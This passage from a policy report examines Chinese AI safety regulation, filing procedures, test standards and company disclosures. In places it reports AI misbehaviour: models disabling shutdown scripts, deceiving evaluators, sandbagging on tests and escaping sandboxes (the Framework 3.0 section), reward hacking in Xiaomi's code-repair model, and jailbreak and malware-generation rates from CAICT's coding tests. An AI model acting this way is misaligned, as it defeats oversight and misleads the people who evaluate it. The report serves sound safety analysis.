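Events in late 2026 fit this view less well. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, including independent evaluations of frontier risks, which no major Chinese AI company had done before. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to make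 the model less useful for cyberattacks and harmful biological research.

Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 on 4 November and promised the system card within days. The company could hardly have arranged the outside evaluations and written the 81-page card in that time, so it must already have done frontier safety work that no comparison could yet include. This is the most relevant kind of undercount, but it may have lasted only weeks and concerns one model. It does not show that Tencent had tested its 2025 models in the same way.

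Thorbecke also argues that a government preoccupied with control has little incentive to tolerate AI systems it cannot control. This is a reason to doubt that political control and frontier safety will remain such separate concerns.

### How much silence should count

Bayes' rule shows how far a company's silence should change a reader's mind. Call a company careful if it has seriously tested its best model for frontier risks, and careless if it hasn't. The rule is:

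odds of careful after silence = odds of careful before × (chance that a careful company is silent ÷ chance that a careless company is silent)

If careful and careless companies are almost equally likely to be silent, the fraction is close to one and silence barely changes the odds that a company is careful. The table shows the calculation for two imaginary groups of 200 companies, half of them careful. A few of the careless companies publish something, such as a superficial test that readers mistake for a serious one.

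| | Publishing is risky and brings little gain | Publishing is cheap and expected |
|---|---|---|
| Careful companies that stay silent | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Careless companies that stay silent | 99 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Silent companies in total | 189 | 115 |
| Chance that a silent company is careful | 48% | 17% |

In the first group, a company's silence lowers the chance that it is careful from 50% to 48%, so a grader who fails every silent company would fail 90 careful ones. In the second group, silence lowers the chance to 17%, so a low mark is a reasonable guess.

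Sun's account of the incentives suggests that Chinese companies were close to the first group for most of the period covered by the comparisons. Their readiness to publish other technical work suggests that they were closer to the second. Tencent's system card should also change the estimate, because it shows that a large Chinese company can publish frontier tests. If half of the careful companies in the first group now published, the chance that a silent company in that group was careful would fall to 34%. Silence would then be a stronger sign in 2027 than in 2025 that a company was not careful.

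DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud's refusal to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey adds less evidence than it seems to, because the institute prints the full responses in its report. A company that is afraid to publish its results has the same reason to leave the survey blank. If a grader treated the refusal as independent evidence, with the same chances as in the second group, the 17% would fall to about 4%, but it should stay at 17% if every company that avoids publishing also avoids surveys. Z.ai did answer, saying it had commissioned no external testing before release, which is much more informative than a refusal.

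Bayes' rule also limits the undercount argument. Suppose a reader initially believes that only one company in five is careful. In the first group, silence lowers that estimate from 20% to 19%. Showing that silence means little therefore only returns the estimate to 20%, which may be low for good reasons. To raise it above 20%, defenders of the companies need positive evidence of testing, such as Tencent's system card or a confirmed version of the DeepSeek report.

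### Whether American companies hide as much

American companies also report to governments confidentially. California's SB 53, one of the state laws that make large developers publish safety documents, also requires them to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks, and Anthropic does not publish the results.

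Other work stays inside the companies. The Future of Life Institute could not grade how well any company protects its model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose their protections. Only OpenAI explained how its external testing related to internal use of a model, and it admitted that its staff had used the model widely for a period before that testing finished. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies that had published a whistleblowing policy. For Meta and Google DeepMind, the institute had to rely on survey answers and related documents.

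A comparison is unfair to Chinese companies only if they hide a larger share of their work than American companies do. The numbers in this table are also invented.

| | Tests run | Tests published | Share hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 20 | 12 | 40% |
| Chinese company, equally secretive | 10 | 6 | 40% |
| Chinese company, more secretive | 10 | 2 | 80% |

The American company has run 20 tests, and each Chinese company has run ten. When the American and Chinese companies are equally secretive, a grader sees 12 tests against six and gets the ratio right. The visible gap of six tests is smaller than the true gap of ten, so the Chinese company looks slightly better than it should. When the Chinese company hides 80% of its tests, the American one appears to have done six times as much. Correcting this serious distortion still leaves the Chinese company behind, because a company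 that had published two tests would need 18 unpublished ones to match the American total.

The hidden share of safety work is probably larger in China than in the United States, since American laws require companies to publish some of this material and the Chinese filing rules don't. But this doesn't help estimate how much work a company did if it has published nothing. A company with no published biological tests might have run 20 or none, and multiplying its published count of zero by a correction factor would give zero in either case.

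### The factual disagreements

The three views lead to different expectations on several points of fact:

1. **The contents of the filings.** If the comparisons seriously undercount work on frontier risk, and the regulator is where that work goes, some filings should include tests for weapons, hacking or loss of control. Lee and Colville's arguments suggest that such tests will be rare beside those for political content.

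2. **DeepSeek's unpublished evaluation.** It might have been a thorough study of biological and cyber risks, or a short exercise about social stability. The South China Morning Post's sources may also have been wrong.

3. **The cost of publishing.** Sun's explanation implies that officials or investors would react badly to a frank risk report. If Tencent suffers no harm from its system card, fear becomes a poorer explanation for other companies' silence.

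4. **The July 2025 disclosures.** Defenders of the companies expect them to describe specific practices under the industry pledge. Critics expect general statements that no grader could use.

5. **The start of frontier testing.** Chinese companies may have tested for frontier risks for years and begun to publish in 2026, or they may have begun both at about the same time. Only the former would make the older grades badly wrong.

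6. **The hidden share in each country.** The undercount view needs Chinese companies to hide a larger share of their frontier work than American companies do, and to have done enough of it for the difference to matter.

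## What companies submit to the Chinese regulator

The CAC does not publish the filings, but outsiders can work out most of what a filing must contain. The regulations and technical standards are public, the city of Guangzhou has issued instructions for applicants, and lawyers who have taken companies through the process have described it.

The duty to file comes from China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The Measures apply to services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and complete a filing if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".

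Almost any chatbot meets that description. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, draws on interviews with several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through filings. It found that the rule generally covers every generative product open to the public, including those offered through a programming interface (API). Officials may also apply it to some products meant only for businesses.

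### Three procedures with similar names

A company may have to deal with three procedures, and only the large-model filing involves the full security assessment.

| | Algorithm filing (算法备案) | Large-model filing (大模型备案) | Registration (登记) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Recommendation feeds, synthetic media and other algorithms that could influence the public | Generative AI services offered to the public | Public apps that call an already filed model |
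| Timing | Originally within ten working days after launch | Before launch | Before launch |
| Assessment report | A self-assessment of the algorithm | A full security assessment | None |
| Public records | 3,234 for synthetic media by April 2025 | 868 by the end of April 2026 | 530 by the end of April 2026 |

The algorithm filing began in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The company fills in an online form, promises to obey the rules, describes how it manages its algorithms and supplies a short text for publication. Bit Wise's sources regard this filing mostly as a formality. A company with a chatbot typically completes it before the large-model filing, in which officials test the model themselves.

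Registration is for companies that build on someone else's model. If a hospital's appointment assistant sends its questions to a filed Qwen model, the hospital has to register the assistant, but it doesn't have to submit an assessment report.

The totals in the table combine several announcements. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 filings and 435 registrations by the end of 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) adds 48 filings and 46 registrations for January and February, and Digital Policy Alert later added 72 filings and 49 registrations for March and April. About 38% of these entries are registrations, which have no assessment report of their own, so counting all 1,398 as evidence of safety testing would count many models more than once.

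### From application to approval

Suppose a startup in Guangzhou wants to launch a chatbot. The city government's undated guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out what happens. The startup notifies the provincial branch of the CAC and receives a form. It then assesses its own model and assembles the documents:

- the form, with details of the company, the service, the algorithm, the training data and the way the company moderates content
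- the security assessment report
- the service agreement and privacy policy that users will see
- the rules it gave to the workers who labelled its training data
- its list of blocked keywords
- its set of test questions
- test accounts for the officials.

Officials get two kinds of test account, one with the company's additional moderation and one without it. A chatbot can appear safe because of a keyword filter that sits outside the model, and the second kind of account lets officials see what the model does when that filter is off.

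The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is dissatisfied, the startup revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits again. Once the province approves, the application goes to the national CAC, which does its own review of the documents and the technology. If the startup passes, it receives a filing number, but if it fails, it has to start a new filing.

Practice may differ elsewhere. Some of Bit Wise's sources said provincial offices run their own tests, while others said they only forward documents to Beijing. Several lawyers had heard that the CAC uses outside agencies for the testing, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones. Nobody has published the official test questions, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content would be the main concern.

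The process typically takes two to five months, according to *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's study of more than 6,000 registry records. Companies may have to retrain a model several times before officials accept it. They also have to plan for the filing early. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026) warns foreign companies that it can affect their choice of model, their hosting and their moderation system. Sabio's firm helps companies enter the Chinese market, so it has a reason to make the process sound difficult, but the documents required in Guangzhou support the warning.

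Scholars disagree about whether this is a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that many companies merely register their assessments with local offices, and Matt Sheehan, who argues that officials created something closer to a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The Guangzhou procedure fits Sheehan's account better, because the startup gets no number until two levels of government have approved its model.

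Services without the required permits also risk removal from app stores. In July 2023, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services, because they lacked Chinese permits under earlier rules, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), the law firm Han Kun's guide to filing and security assessment.

Outsiders can't calculate a failure rate, because the CAC announces only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can always change its model and try again. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated that China had 305 models, about 45% of which had completed a filing. The CAC had not necessarily rejected the rest, because research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

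The volume of filings probably limits how deeply officials can test each model. In 2025, 446 filings succeeded, almost two every working day, not counting repeat submissions. One of the lawyers said in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering using the full procedure only for models it judged high-risk.

### The security assessment

Two documents describe the assessment in detail. The first is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually called TC260-003, from TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The second is its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but it exists partly to support filings,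 so an applicant would need a good reason to ignore it.

Under TC260-003, the company records whether it meets each requirement, with evidence for each answer. It can do this itself or hire an outside agency. If it does the assessment itself, its legal representative must sign the report, along with the people responsible for the overall assessment and for the legal part of it. A company that misses a requirement can still submit the report if it explains why and describes how it plans to meet the requirement later.

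Both documents list the same 31 risks. Each group's minimum in the table is the minimum per risk multiplied by the number of risks.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions | Minimum blocked keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 400 | 1,600 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 450 | 900 |
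| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 | None |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 140 | None |
| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Gross inaccuracy, useless answers | 40 | None |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 | 2,500 |

The company needs at least 2,000 test questions in all, so it can choose the topics of the other 870. It also needs at least 10,000 keywords, and should update the keywords every week and the questions every month.

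Another 1,000 questions test whether the model refuses at the right times. It should refuse half of them, which cover the first two groups of risks, and answer the other half, which cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. The company tries at least 300 questions from each half. The model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first half and no more than 5% of those from the second, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every question that mentions politics. It isn't clear how an assessor would classify stock replies that avoid a question without openly refusing it, like those the China Media Project received when it asked about Uyghur culture.

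The company also checks its training data. Before collecting material from a source, such as a website, it examines a sample and rejects the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy". It checks again after collecting the material. People then inspect at least 4,000 items from the training data, of which 96% must be clean, and software inspects at least a tenth of the data, of which 98% must be clean. GB/T 45654 applies both inspections separately to text, images, audio and video.

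The standards only require companies to filter for the listed content risks, but a company could also use these filters to remove dangerous technical knowledge. Tencent did something similar when it limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data.

Some of the other requirements would count as good safety practice anywhere. Under GB/T 45654, a company should look for backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input can trigger), audit its code for vulnerabilities, keep its training systems separate from those that serve users, and prepare for emergencies. An assessor should also interview the staff who monitor the service to see whether they understand their duties. A Western comparison would probably miss most of this work and so undercount the safety work Chinese companies do, although little of what it missed would concern weapons or loss of control.

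It is less certain how well companies meet these requirements. In a note on its translation, CSET says it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter ones while its AI companies compete so fiercely. In September 2026, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's technical centre, said that China urgently needed routine professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components and to measure the strength of models' safeguards, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an article on the website of China National Radio. By then, GB/T 45654's requirement that companies check for backdoors had been in force for ten months. A filing may therefore record that a company has a procedure without showing that anyone competent has tested it.

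### How many bad answers a passing model may give

In the main test of a model's answers, a person checks its replies to at least 1,000 questions from the company's bank. At least 90% of the replies must contain none of the 31 risks. The company repeats the test with automated checks and the same pass rate. In the refusal test, a model can answer up to 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse and still pass.

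The 90% pass rate applies to the whole sample, not to each risk, so a model can do very badly on several risks and still pass. For example, a bank of 2,000 questions could include the minimum of 20 on each of nine risks from the last three groups, such as privacy, defamation and trade secrets. Those 180 questions would be 9% of the bank. A model that got all of them wrong and everything else right would give about 90 bad answers in a sample of 1,000, and would usually pass. Officials might notice the pattern in their own tests, but the written pass rate wouldn't require them to act on it.

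Even a perfect score would leave a good deal unknown. If a fraction *p* of a model's answers to this kind of question are bad, and the company picks *n* questions at random, then:

chance of seeing no bad answers = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When a model's failure rate *p* is 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no failures in a sample of *n* questions is about 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean sample of 1,000 is therefore good evidence that the model fails less often than about 3 times in 1,000, while a clean sample of 300 is good evidence only that it fails less often than about once in 100. Neither sample is large enough to distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails once in 10,000 questions.

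| True rate of bad answers | Chance that 1,000 questions reveal none | Bad answers to 10 million such questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Under 0.01% | 100,000 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 5% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 100 |

This is tolerable for most content risks, because an occasional rude or defamatory answer does limited damage and the company can correct the model when someone complains. But someone who wants help with a pathogen may need only one good answer and can rephrase the request repeatedly. The formula also assumes that users' questions resemble those in the bank, whereas an attacker would look for questions the company hadn't thought of. American companies' refusal tests have the same statistical weakness. More important for the undercount, a company can't estimate any failure rate for pathogen questions if its bank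 contains none.

### What the public registry shows

Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* compiled the CAC's published records up to April 2025. An entry lists the filing number, the approval date, the names of the service and its owner, and the province. Depending on the type of record, it may also include a brief description, whether the service is for businesses or consumers, and the app or website where people can use it. The entries include no test scores or other details of the security assessment.

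Even as a list of models, the registry is incomplete. Qian found that it lists model families and generally does not show updates. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share a single "DeepSeek" entry. A researcher trying to match the 857 releases in the SemiAnalysis count to security assessments would find one entry for dozens of models and could not tell which ones officials had tested.

Under GB/T 45654, a company should reassess its model after an important update and record the results. The standard describes this as an in-house assessment, so the record may never reach the CAC. DeepSeek could have assessed V4 thoroughly while the regulator's files still describe a much older model. Officials may therefore not have seen some of the work that outsiders assume is in the filings.

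The number of entries is also a poor measure of effort. Trivium China counted 66 records for Alibaba and its affiliates and three for DeepSeek, mostly because Alibaba has more subsidiaries and apps. Qian reports that dozens of cities offer companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan per filing (about $71,500 to $715,000), and that Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. A company might file a minor model mainly for the money.

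The confidential part includes the assessment report, the test questions, the blocked keywords, the labelling rules, and whatever officials found and asked the company to change. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires the officials and agencies involved to protect trade secrets they learn about. That duty doesn't apply to the company, which could presumably publish its own test scores. Confidentiality therefore explains why the CAC doesn't release the results better than it explains why companies don't.

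Some of the required information is also public. GB/T 45654 requires providers to tell users about a service's limitations, the models and algorithms it uses, and the personal information it collects. This information is on the company's website or in the service agreement, usually in Chinese.

### Whether filings cover frontier risk

TC260-003 addressed frontier risk in a paragraph of its fourth chapter. The paragraph required providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the danger that a model could help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But the security assessment covered only chapters five to eight, so a company could complete the report without testing for any of these risks. GB/T 45654 omits the paragraph.

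Together, the three question banks contain at least 3,000 questions, none of which has to concern pathogens, malware or loss of control. A company could still include a few that do. Instructions for a biological weapon, for example, might count as promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health, both of which are on the list of 31 risks. The results would show how often the model refused to help, but not how much it could have helped. The virologists in the earlier example needed a version that did not refuse. The second test account wouldn't provide one, because switching off a filter presumably leaves the model's own training to refuse in place.

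A company also has little reason to volunteer such results. They could worry officials and delay the launch, and leaving them out would not count against the company under the written standards.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) takes a more optimistic view of the Interim Measures, describing them as a foundation for emergency preparedness because they give the government oversight of frontier AI and require an evaluation before release. Officials can hold back a model they dislike, a power few other governments have. But the paper lists the criteria a provider must show it meets as socialist values, non-discrimination, fair commercial dealing, respect for individual rights, and adequate transparency and reliability, and a model could meet all of these and still be very good at hacking.

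Zhang Linghan, who is listed among the drafters of both standards, has said that Chinese frontier regulation depends partly on "timely reporting to the government." Neither standard contains a procedure for reporting frontier results, so if companies do make such reports, they probably make them separately from the filing, perhaps in meetings that produce no standard document.

As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found no binding national rule on frontier risk. The most important new document since then is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written under the CAC's guidance and released on 14 September. It addresses frontier risk much more directly than the filing standards do. It lists models that obtain system access without permission, deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It describes reports of models that disabled a shutdown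 script, deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. The framework also warns that AI agents could launch cyberattacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate goal.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the previous year's version, which it described as a roadmap for future standards.

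The framework is guidance, however. In an interview published by the Hangzhou news site 杭州网 (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that it is not mandatory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. An official might now ask a company whether its new model resists being shut down, and the company would be unwise to ignore the question. But such a question is much less demanding than a required test with a pass rate, and there is no sign yet that the CAC has added frontier tests to the filing.

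Compliance Week argues that China could extend the assessment from a model's content to its capabilities without a new law, by writing new standards on what triggers a review and what evidence developers must file. Companies might then have to disclose advanced hacking abilities, for instance, or report again after retraining a model. The change might be slow. TC260-003's successor took effect 20 months after TC260-003 was released, and at the same pace a standard following Framework 3.0 would take effect in May 2028. TC260 could move faster by issuing another technical document first, as it did in 2024.

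The main reason for caution is that officials may ask for more than the written standards require. Bit Wise's sources described procedures that changed constantly and differed between companies, and those interviews are more than two years old. A few recent filings for the most capable models might well include something on hacking or loss of control. But it would be surprising if most of the 868 filings did, because no standard requires it, the lawyers expected content to come first, and many of the services are narrow products such as medical assistants.

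### Models that need no filing

The Interim Measures don't apply to a company that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a developer can let its own engineers use a new model for months without filing anything. This makes sense for content safety, since the public never sees the answers, but it leaves a large gap for loss of control, because a model that writes code on the company's own servers might do serious damage before anyone launches it as a chatbot. Qian also lists military and other non-public research among the activities the registry doesn't capture.

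Downloadable weights are harder to classify. The filing standards define a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive interface, a programming interface or similar means. A file of weights on Hugging Face doesn't fit that definition well, so releasing one probably requires no filing in itself. Most of the leading developers also run a chatbot in China, which does require a filing, but that assessment covers the chatbot with its filters and monitoring staff, not the versions other people make from the downloaded weights. A company that adapts the weights for a public chatbot in China has to file for its own service, while someone who removes the model's refusals and runs it at home doesn't have to file anything.

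The system also doesn't cover services offered only abroad. Bit Wise suggested in 2024 that some companies might launch overseas first while they waited for approval at home. That wait is two to five months, so users abroad could be asking a Chinese model about pathogens well before any Chinese official had tested it.

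## What is published in Chinese and what English readers miss

Outsiders can't read confidential filings, but they can look for safety documents that companies have published in Chinese. The reports that graders rely on most are already in English, so language is probably not the main reason for the low marks, and translation may not fix much of the undercount.

### The language of the main reports

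DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 models, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), is in English. It covers the models' design and training, and tests of search, office work and coding. It also has a section on how well V4 writes Chinese, but none of its headings mentions safety. Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) is also in English, as are the other five companies' reports on somewhat older models.

| Developer | A main technical report and its language | Public information on safety |
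|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 (2026), English | No safety heading in the report; a separate risk policy since December 2026 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 (2026), English | A hacking score, reported as a measure of skill |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 (2025), English | No biological or chemical tests of Qwen 3.5 Max that the Future of Life Institute could find by June 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 (2025), English | A red-teaming section in the report; later work to curb Kimi's hacking abilities |
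| MiniMax | MiniMax-M1 (2025), English | Some discussion in its stock-market prospectus |
| ByteDance | Seed1.5-Thinking (2025), English | Plans for a department that will work on weapons risks, among others |
| Tencent | Hunyuan-Large (2024), English | An 81-page system card for the newer Hy4, with independent evaluations |

Most of these companies have since released stronger models. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026), a study of how models reason, tested Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 Max. *EA-Bench* (2026), which measures how well models cope with imperfect instructions, includes Hy4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro. These companies want engineers abroad to use their models, so it would be odd, though possible, for one to have switched to Chinese for its latest report.

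A grader who reads Chinese would learn no more from DeepSeek's V4 report than one who doesn't, which considerably weakens the claim that graders miss safety work because they can't read Chinese. Chinese-language disclosures could still matter, but they would have to be in separate documents, and a company would need some reason to describe its training in English and its safety tests only in Chinese.

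Western readers have noticed the gap in DeepSeek's reports before. When the company released V3.2, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* praised the model but criticized DeepSeek for apparently not testing its safety before release. The lack of a safety section doesn't prove that DeepSeek skipped testing, particularly as it reportedly evaluated frontier risks in private. But Transformer had not missed a safety section that was published only in Chinese.

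English readers can also miss safety work that is in English. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the phone maker Xiaomi, describes a form of reward hacking in a model the company trained to repair software. The model earned a reward if its repair passed a set of tests. Sometimes it found and used the fix that human programmers had already published instead of working out the answer.

Xiaomi collected such cases and turned them into training examples in which the model reconsiders and revises the faulty step in its reasoning, then returns to the task as assigned. It also prepared the training environments to make cheating harder, screened them with adversarial tests and audited the model throughout training. Xiaomi says the examples improved the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend.

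All of this is in a subsection of the chapter on training, so a reader who searched the contents list for "safety" would probably miss it. Xiaomi is also missing from both the AI Safety Index and the SemiAnalysis count. People undercount this work because of which companies and headings they check, so translation wouldn't fix the problem.

### Company documents in Chinese

Companies publish some material only in Chinese, usually including the user notices required by the filing standard. These notices can show that a company warned people about a service's limitations, but a general warning that a chatbot makes mistakes is little evidence of whether anyone tested it for hacking.

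The July 2025 disclosures about the industry pledge look more promising, especially if any of them describes a specific red-teaming exercise and gives its date and result.

AI Safety in China reports that 13 Chinese companies signed further commitments in early February 2026, covering the safety of AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. After the Seoul commitments, there is good reason to wait and see whether the signatories keep their promises.

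WeChat posts are harder to find than ordinary web pages because search engines outside China cover them poorly. CAICT announced the first results of its safety benchmark on WeChat in April 2024. A researcher who doesn't use WeChat could easily miss a company's announcement there. This is partly a problem of access, not only of language, since a Chinese speaker who searched only on Google might miss it too.

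Standards drafts name the companies that helped write them, which shows that a company sent someone to discuss safety but not what it does with its own models. In March 2026 TC260, the standards committee, set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by the director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. The four vice-chairs come from CAICT and other state bodies, so even a full translation of the group's announcement would reveal little about companies.

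### ByteDance's two departments

Two reports about ByteDance show how much difference the original Chinese can make. In August 2026, TechNode reported on an "AI data and safety" department, a name that suggests safety is half of its work.

The financial news site 华尔街见闻 republished *继Seed、Flow后，字节又成立一个AI一级部门，直指「数据」*, a story from a publication of the Chinese outlet 36kr. It describes a new AI department at ByteDance whose core job is to provide text, images and other data for all of the company's models. One of the teams that went into the department had about 100 people, and its functions included safety compliance, procurement and data engineering. ByteDance had not replied to the reporters' questions when the story was published.

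*字节AI数据部门“升咖”，但还是没有交给科学家* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网), mentions safety in much the same way. After explaining how ByteDance's AI data department finds, buys, labels and filters data, it adds that staff must also deal with copyright, privacy and safety. That work may well be useful, but it sounds more like making sure a dataset is legal than testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. In this case, reading the Chinese should lower an outsider's estimate of ByteDance's work on frontier risk.

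In October, ByteDance's Seed division announced a new Model-Alignment & Preparedness department in an internal email. The Chinese news site The Paper reported it on 13 October, and English versions appeared the same day. According to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026), the department will write rules for how models should behave, test their safety, build protections and monitor risks. Its remit covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and keeping AI agents within the limits people have authorised.

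Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) cites The Paper as calling ByteDance Seed's new department the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier laboratory. If so, most leading Chinese companies had probably given this work less organisational weight before then. But TechNode reports that members of an existing Responsible AI team would move to the new department. That team had presumably already done some work in this area, but the email about its transfer doesn't describe it.

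Language was hardly a barrier here, since English readers learned of this department within hours. The bigger problem was that the information came from an internal email. Seed also plans to work more with independent evaluators. If they publish their results, outsiders will learn far more than they could from a translation of the email.

### CAICT's test of 15 coding models

CAICT's publications are the strongest case for reading Chinese sources because they contain test results. The think tank is linked to China's industry ministry and has tested models since 2024. In July 2025, it rated 15 open-source coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and it published the full results in November.

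| CAICT's rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

"Controllable" appears to be the best rating on this scale. The summaries in ChinAI and AI Safety in China don't give the cut-offs, so a reader can't tell how close a medium-risk model came to a low or high rating. The ratings also combine malfunction, such as inventing facts or writing faulty code, with misuse, such as writing malware for a criminal. A "high" rating therefore doesn't mean that CAICT expected a catastrophe.

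The misuse results are still worrying. According to AI Safety in China, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of their attempts by describing what they wanted in words, and 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40% of the time when testers used more advanced tricks to get around the safeguards, and resisted 53.7% of the time when asked to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

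To pass the CAC's filing standard, a model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. This figure isn't directly comparable with CAICT's results, since CAICT's testers used deliberate attacks and the filing questions are mostly about forbidden content. Some of the coding models may also never have needed a filing. But the contrast fits the view that Chinese developers have put much more effort into content safety than into hacking risks.

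Anyone can download these models, so CAICT could have tested them without the companies' help. The results are evidence about the models, but only indirect evidence of what the companies did. A company might have run the same tests months earlier and failed to fix a problem they revealed, or it might have first heard of the problem from CAICT.

### What the anonymous ratings reveal about each company

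Even without the models' names, readers can work out each company's best and worst possible results, given how many of its models were tested. The last column gives the chance that a company had at least one high-risk model if the ratings were unrelated to who made the model.

| Company | Models tested | Best possible result | Worst possible result | Chance of at least one high-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
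| DeepSeek | 2 | 1 controllable, 1 low | 2 high | 26% |
| Zhipu | 4 | 1 controllable, 3 low | 2 high, 2 medium | 48% |
| Alibaba | 9 | 1 controllable, 3 low, 5 medium | 2 high, 7 medium | 86% |

DeepSeek could have had two of the safest models or the two most dangerous ones. Only four models in the test were rated better than medium, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been rated medium or worse, which is the only firm conclusion about any company. Alibaba's 86% comes entirely from having more models in the test, so it is not a sign of carelessness.

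Without the companies' names, a grader can't credit a company for training its model well or blame one for ignoring the problem. Giving all three the average rating would penalize whichever did best. CAICT could publish the names by adding one column.

Some other figures are hard to use for the same reason. ChinAI quotes CAICT's finding that one 2025 Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful content rose by 200% when testers tried to induce it. The quotation doesn't name the model or give the starting rate. A 200% increase could be a rise from 1% to 3% or a much more serious one from 20% to 60%.

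CAICT occasionally names models. In a joint test with the Chinese company Ant Group, it found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes involved sensitive categories, and it described this as a new kind of content security risk. This is the clearest published link between a company and a result, and it again concerns content.

Even specialists can overlook these tests. In the summer of 2025, Jeffrey Ding reviewed three Chinese benchmarks in ChinAI's *Abandoned?* and concluded that CAICT's had narrowed, because its latest update covered only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Ding later wrote that this was wrong and that the review had missed the coding tests. Ding translates Chinese writing on AI most weeks, so the difficulty was finding the results rather than reading them.

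The same review found no new results in well over a year for two other Chinese safety benchmarks, so English readers who ignored them during that time missed very little. SuperCLUE-Safety had last added models in January 2024, and the page for Flames, from Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University, had not changed since December 2023.

### What the 2026 benchmark adds

CAICT released a much broader version of its benchmark on 10 February 2026. The original covered harmful content, attacks on a model's safeguards, and safety in applications. The new version adds three areas:

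- frontier safety, which includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields
- safety in particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport
- safety of AI agents and the platforms they run on.

The first of these would answer a common criticism of Chinese testing, which CAICT itself has made. It observed in its November 2025 report that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

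CAICT's first benchmark, in April 2024, already covered some frontier topics, including tests of whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity. But the results CAICT published in 2025 dealt with hallucinations and coding models. This is a reason for caution about the 2026 version, since the published results may again cover less than the tests CAICT announced.

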